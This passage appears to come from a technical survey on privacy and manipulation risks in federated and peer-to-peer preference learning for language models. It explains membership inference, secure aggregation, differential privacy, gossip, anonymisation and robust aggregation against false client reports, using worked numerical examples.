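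| Mistral 7B | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.56 / 0.51 |

PPO reveals less about the comparisons because they reach the language model only through the reward model. In the film task, the positive review was always preferred, and Feng and colleagues explain that large models learn this rule so easily that comparisons inside and outside the training data look alike. An annotator's unusual choices may therefore be more exposed than predictable ones.

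The low figures for PPO describe only the final language model. Reward models learn directly from comparisons, as a DPO policy does, so clients who send their reward models to a server can take little reassurance from these figures. The paper's theory also predicts a higher risk with smaller datasets, and individual annotators have very small ones. However, the attacker must already have the prompt and both responses, so the attack is better at confirming a suspicion than at discovering something new.

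### Neighbours can see more than other clients of a server

Removing the server can increase the number of people who see an annotator's updates, because neighbours receive individual models rather than an average. In *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022) compared federated and peer-to-peer training of image classifiers, mostly with 32 or 36 users. Until the models reached consensus, membership inference by a neighbour in the peer-to-peer network was more accurate than by another client in the federated system.

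They also showed that a neighbour can sometimes learn as much as a federated server. An attacker linked to all of a victim's neighbours can calculate the average from which the victim's training step started, subtract it from the model the victim sends and recover the gradient. The researchers reconstructed batches of 16 training images from such gradients. Adding links to the network makes the models more alike, which reduces one kind of leak, but it also gives an attacker more models to combine.

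The extra leakage disappeared when the users' models reached consensus. A similarity graph prevents consensus by design, so annotators' models would still contain personal information however long training lasted. Pasquini and colleagues divided the images at random, so their users had similar data. Annotators with conflicting values might be even easier to tell apart.

### Hiding individual updates in a sum

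Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that reveals the sum of several updates without revealing any one of them. In a common design, pairs of clients agree on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts, so it cancels out in the sum. If two clients hold values of 1 and −1 and agree on the number 40, one sends 41 and the other sends −41. The server learns that the sum is 0 but not who holds which value.

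Secure aggregation works well for federated averaging, which needs only a sum. It can also work with a fixed similarity graph, because each update uses only the weighted sum of the neighbours' models. But most ways of estimating those weights need individual models, predictions or choices, which secure aggregation hides. APPA also needs each group's own scores to decide which groups are badly served. Cryptographic methods could compute similarity scores without exposing the models, but the scores would still reveal who resembles whom.

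Sums over a few neighbours offer little protection. An annotator with only one neighbour receives that neighbour's model, even if the messages are encrypted. Pasquini and colleagues describe another weakness, in which an attacker controls two participants whose neighbours differ by one person. If three annotators have reward gaps of 1, 0.8 and −1, the participant linked to all three receives a sum of 0.8, and the one linked to only the first two receives 1.8. The attacker can subtract the second sum from the first to get the third annotator's gap, −1.

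### Protecting one comparison or one person

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a person from a result, even by combining it with other information. A randomised method 𝓜 is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one protected unit and any set O of possible outputs,

$$P\big[\mathcal{M}(D)\in O\big] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P\big[\mathcal{M}(D')\in O\big] + \delta$$

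A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails. Suppose the protected unit is one choice, ε is 1 and δ is 0. An observer who starts 50% sure that the annotator chose A can become at most 73% sure. Randomised response meets this limit by reporting the true choice 73% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise.

Whether a guarantee covers one comparison or the whole person matters as much as ε. If an annotator makes 50 comparisons and each has a separate guarantee of ε = 1, the guarantee for the whole person is only ε = 50, which gives almost no protection. Someone who always prefers the religious response would have about 37 religious choices in their 50 reports. Protecting the person with ε = 1 requires ε = 0.02 for each report, which makes each report correct only 50.5% of the time.

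Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, worked out what this costs. With n annotators, m comparisons each and d features, their bound on the error of a reward model trained on randomised responses is proportional to

$$\frac{d\sqrt{m}}{\varepsilon\sqrt{n}}$$

Collecting four times as many comparisons from each person therefore doubles the bound. The extra data would normally halve the error, but each report is only a quarter as informative.

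Their alternative, AUP-RLHF, averages the gradient over each person's comparisons, removes outliers and adds noise to the result. Its error bound, d√d/(ε·n√m), falls as each person provides more comparisons. The bound must omit part of the error, because with enough annotators it drops below their own lower bound, which includes ordinary sampling error. They report that AUP-RLHF did better in sentiment and summarisation experiments than other methods that protect all of a person's comparisons.

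AUP-RLHF's theory assumes that a single reward model underlies every annotator's choices. If annotators have conflicting values, a dissenter's average gradient may look like an outlier. The method could then protect privacy partly by removing the annotators whose disagreement the developer wants to learn from.

Protecting only single choices requires less randomness. PrivDPO, the method by Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, randomly rescales the loss on each comparison, which adds randomness only along the direction that reveals the choice and keeps the updates correct on average. The researchers report that it worked well on models with up to 32 billion parameters. But the privacy loss adds up with each pass through the data, so three passes at ε = 1 each give a total of 3. The method also doesn't hide the text, which matters if a doctor's prompt describes a patient.

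Another approach is to release artificial comparisons. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes a method that trains a differentially private reward model for each cluster of comparisons, then uses these models to choose between responses to public prompts. Developers can reuse the resulting data without weakening the privacy guarantee. A small minority may still be hard to represent, because its cluster has fewer comparisons to offset the noise added for privacy.

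### How much noise a network needs

Noise added for privacy distorts an average less when more people contribute to it. If each sender adds independent noise with standard deviation s, the noise in the average over n senders has standard deviation s/√n. This is about 0.03s for 1,000 clients but 0.5s for four neighbours, about 16 times as much. A participant who averages only with neighbours must therefore accept a less accurate result or weaker privacy.

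A trusted server can be more accurate still by averaging the true values and adding noise once. *Muffliato* (Cyffers, Even and colleagues, 2022) notes that, for the same level of privacy, the squared error is n times as large when each of n people adds their own noise. With 1,000 people, the typical error is about 32 times as large.

They also found that gossip, in which participants add noise to their own values and then average repeatedly with their neighbours, can recover much of this loss. By the time a value reaches someone far away, it has mixed with many other people's values and noise, so they measure privacy separately for each pair of participants. If an observer takes part in T exchanges in a network of n people, the average privacy loss to that observer is T/n of what it would be if the observer saw everybody's first message. With 2,000 people and 100 exchanges, that is 5%, though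 close neighbours can learn far more than the average.

The trade-off between privacy and accuracy depends heavily on the shape of the network. In theory, the trade-off on a ring is about the same as with no mixing at all, while on expanders, networks that spread information quickly through few links, it is close to that of a trusted server. Cyffers and colleagues also trained a classifier on housing data split among 2,000 or 4,000 participants. Gossip was about as accurate as a trusted server that averaged equally noisy updates, and redrawing the network after each step spread the privacy loss more evenly. *Differential Privacy of Decentralized Learning* (Koskela and Kulkarni, 2025) later gave a condition that developers can check to see whether noisy gossip matches the privacy of a trusted server.

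These findings are compatible with those of Pasquini and colleagues, who studied attackers close to their victims. Cyffers and colleagues mainly consider people who follow the rules, don't collude and are often far apart in the network. Distance no longer protects people if an attacker can link to anyone.

A similarity graph would probably benefit less from this effect because it keeps annotators linked to the same few people, which limits how far their models mix with everyone else's. In tests on Facebook friendship networks, very little information leaked outside a person's own community. But people may trust their friends more than strangers, and neighbours in a similarity graph may be strangers who happened to make similar choices.

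### Removing names instead of keeping data local

P3L, the method by Kalra and colleagues for learning from anonymous choices, lets the developer see the choices but not who made them. Local training protects annotators differently, because the server never sees their choices directly, although it knows who sent each model.

Kalra and colleagues compared this with a version that used identities. In one test, each simulated user wanted a simulated robot arm in a kitchen to do a different task, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle.

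| Number of possible tasks | Choices predicted correctly, with / without identities | Robot's success rate, with / without identities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% / 90% | 83% / 33% |
| 3 | 84% / 83% | 80% / 24% |
| 4 | 78% / 72% | 66% / 5% |

Removing identities had only a modest effect on predictions but greatly reduced the robot's success. The effect was smaller in some other environments, such as a simpler reaching task where the average reward fell from 31.7 to 28.6.

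Anonymous pooling also gives no formal guarantee of privacy. A prompt may contain a name, and if the dataset includes age, religion and education, a rare combination of them can identify someone. To serve a new user, the system has to learn how much weight they give each shared direction of preference, and those weights describe what that person values. Keeping the weights on the user's device would hide them from the developer.

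### False reports and honest minorities

Clients can exaggerate both their scores and how much data they hold. If the small clinic with 100 of the 1,000 comparisons claimed to have 900, its share of the federated average would rise from a tenth to a half.

Rules that favour badly served groups also reward groups for claiming to be badly served. Suppose three groups each have a running score of 0.80 under APPA, and one starts subtracting 0.30 from every score it reports. This doesn't change which responses it ranks highest, but once its running score reaches 0.50, its weight is 91%, up from 33%.

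Participants in a peer-to-peer network can also send false models. Suppose an annotator averages three models, including their own, and the two honest ones have reward gaps of 1 and 0.8. An attacker who knows these gaps can send −4.8, which makes the average exactly −1. Pasquini and colleagues showed that an attacker linked to all of a victim's neighbours can use this method to replace the victim's whole model. In a similarity graph, an attacker could first imitate the victim's model to get a strong link.

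Robust aggregation limits the influence of extreme updates. One method takes the median of each parameter. Another takes the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. If eight clients report a reward gap of 1 and two report −2, the ordinary average is 0.4, but both the median and a trimmed mean that drops two values from each end are 1. The result is the same whether the two clients are attackers or honest people who disagree with the majority.

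Self-centred clipping limits how far each neighbour can move an annotator's model. A dissenter with a gap of −2 and a limit of 0.5 would treat a neighbour's gap of 1 as −1.5. This protects the dissenter's model but also limits the dissenter's influence on everyone else. Pasquini and colleagues found that clipping weakened their attack without stopping it. They also warn that robust methods give more weight to a participant's own data, so each model reveals more about its owner. A server also cannot take the median of updates that secure aggregation hides from it without much more complex cryptography.
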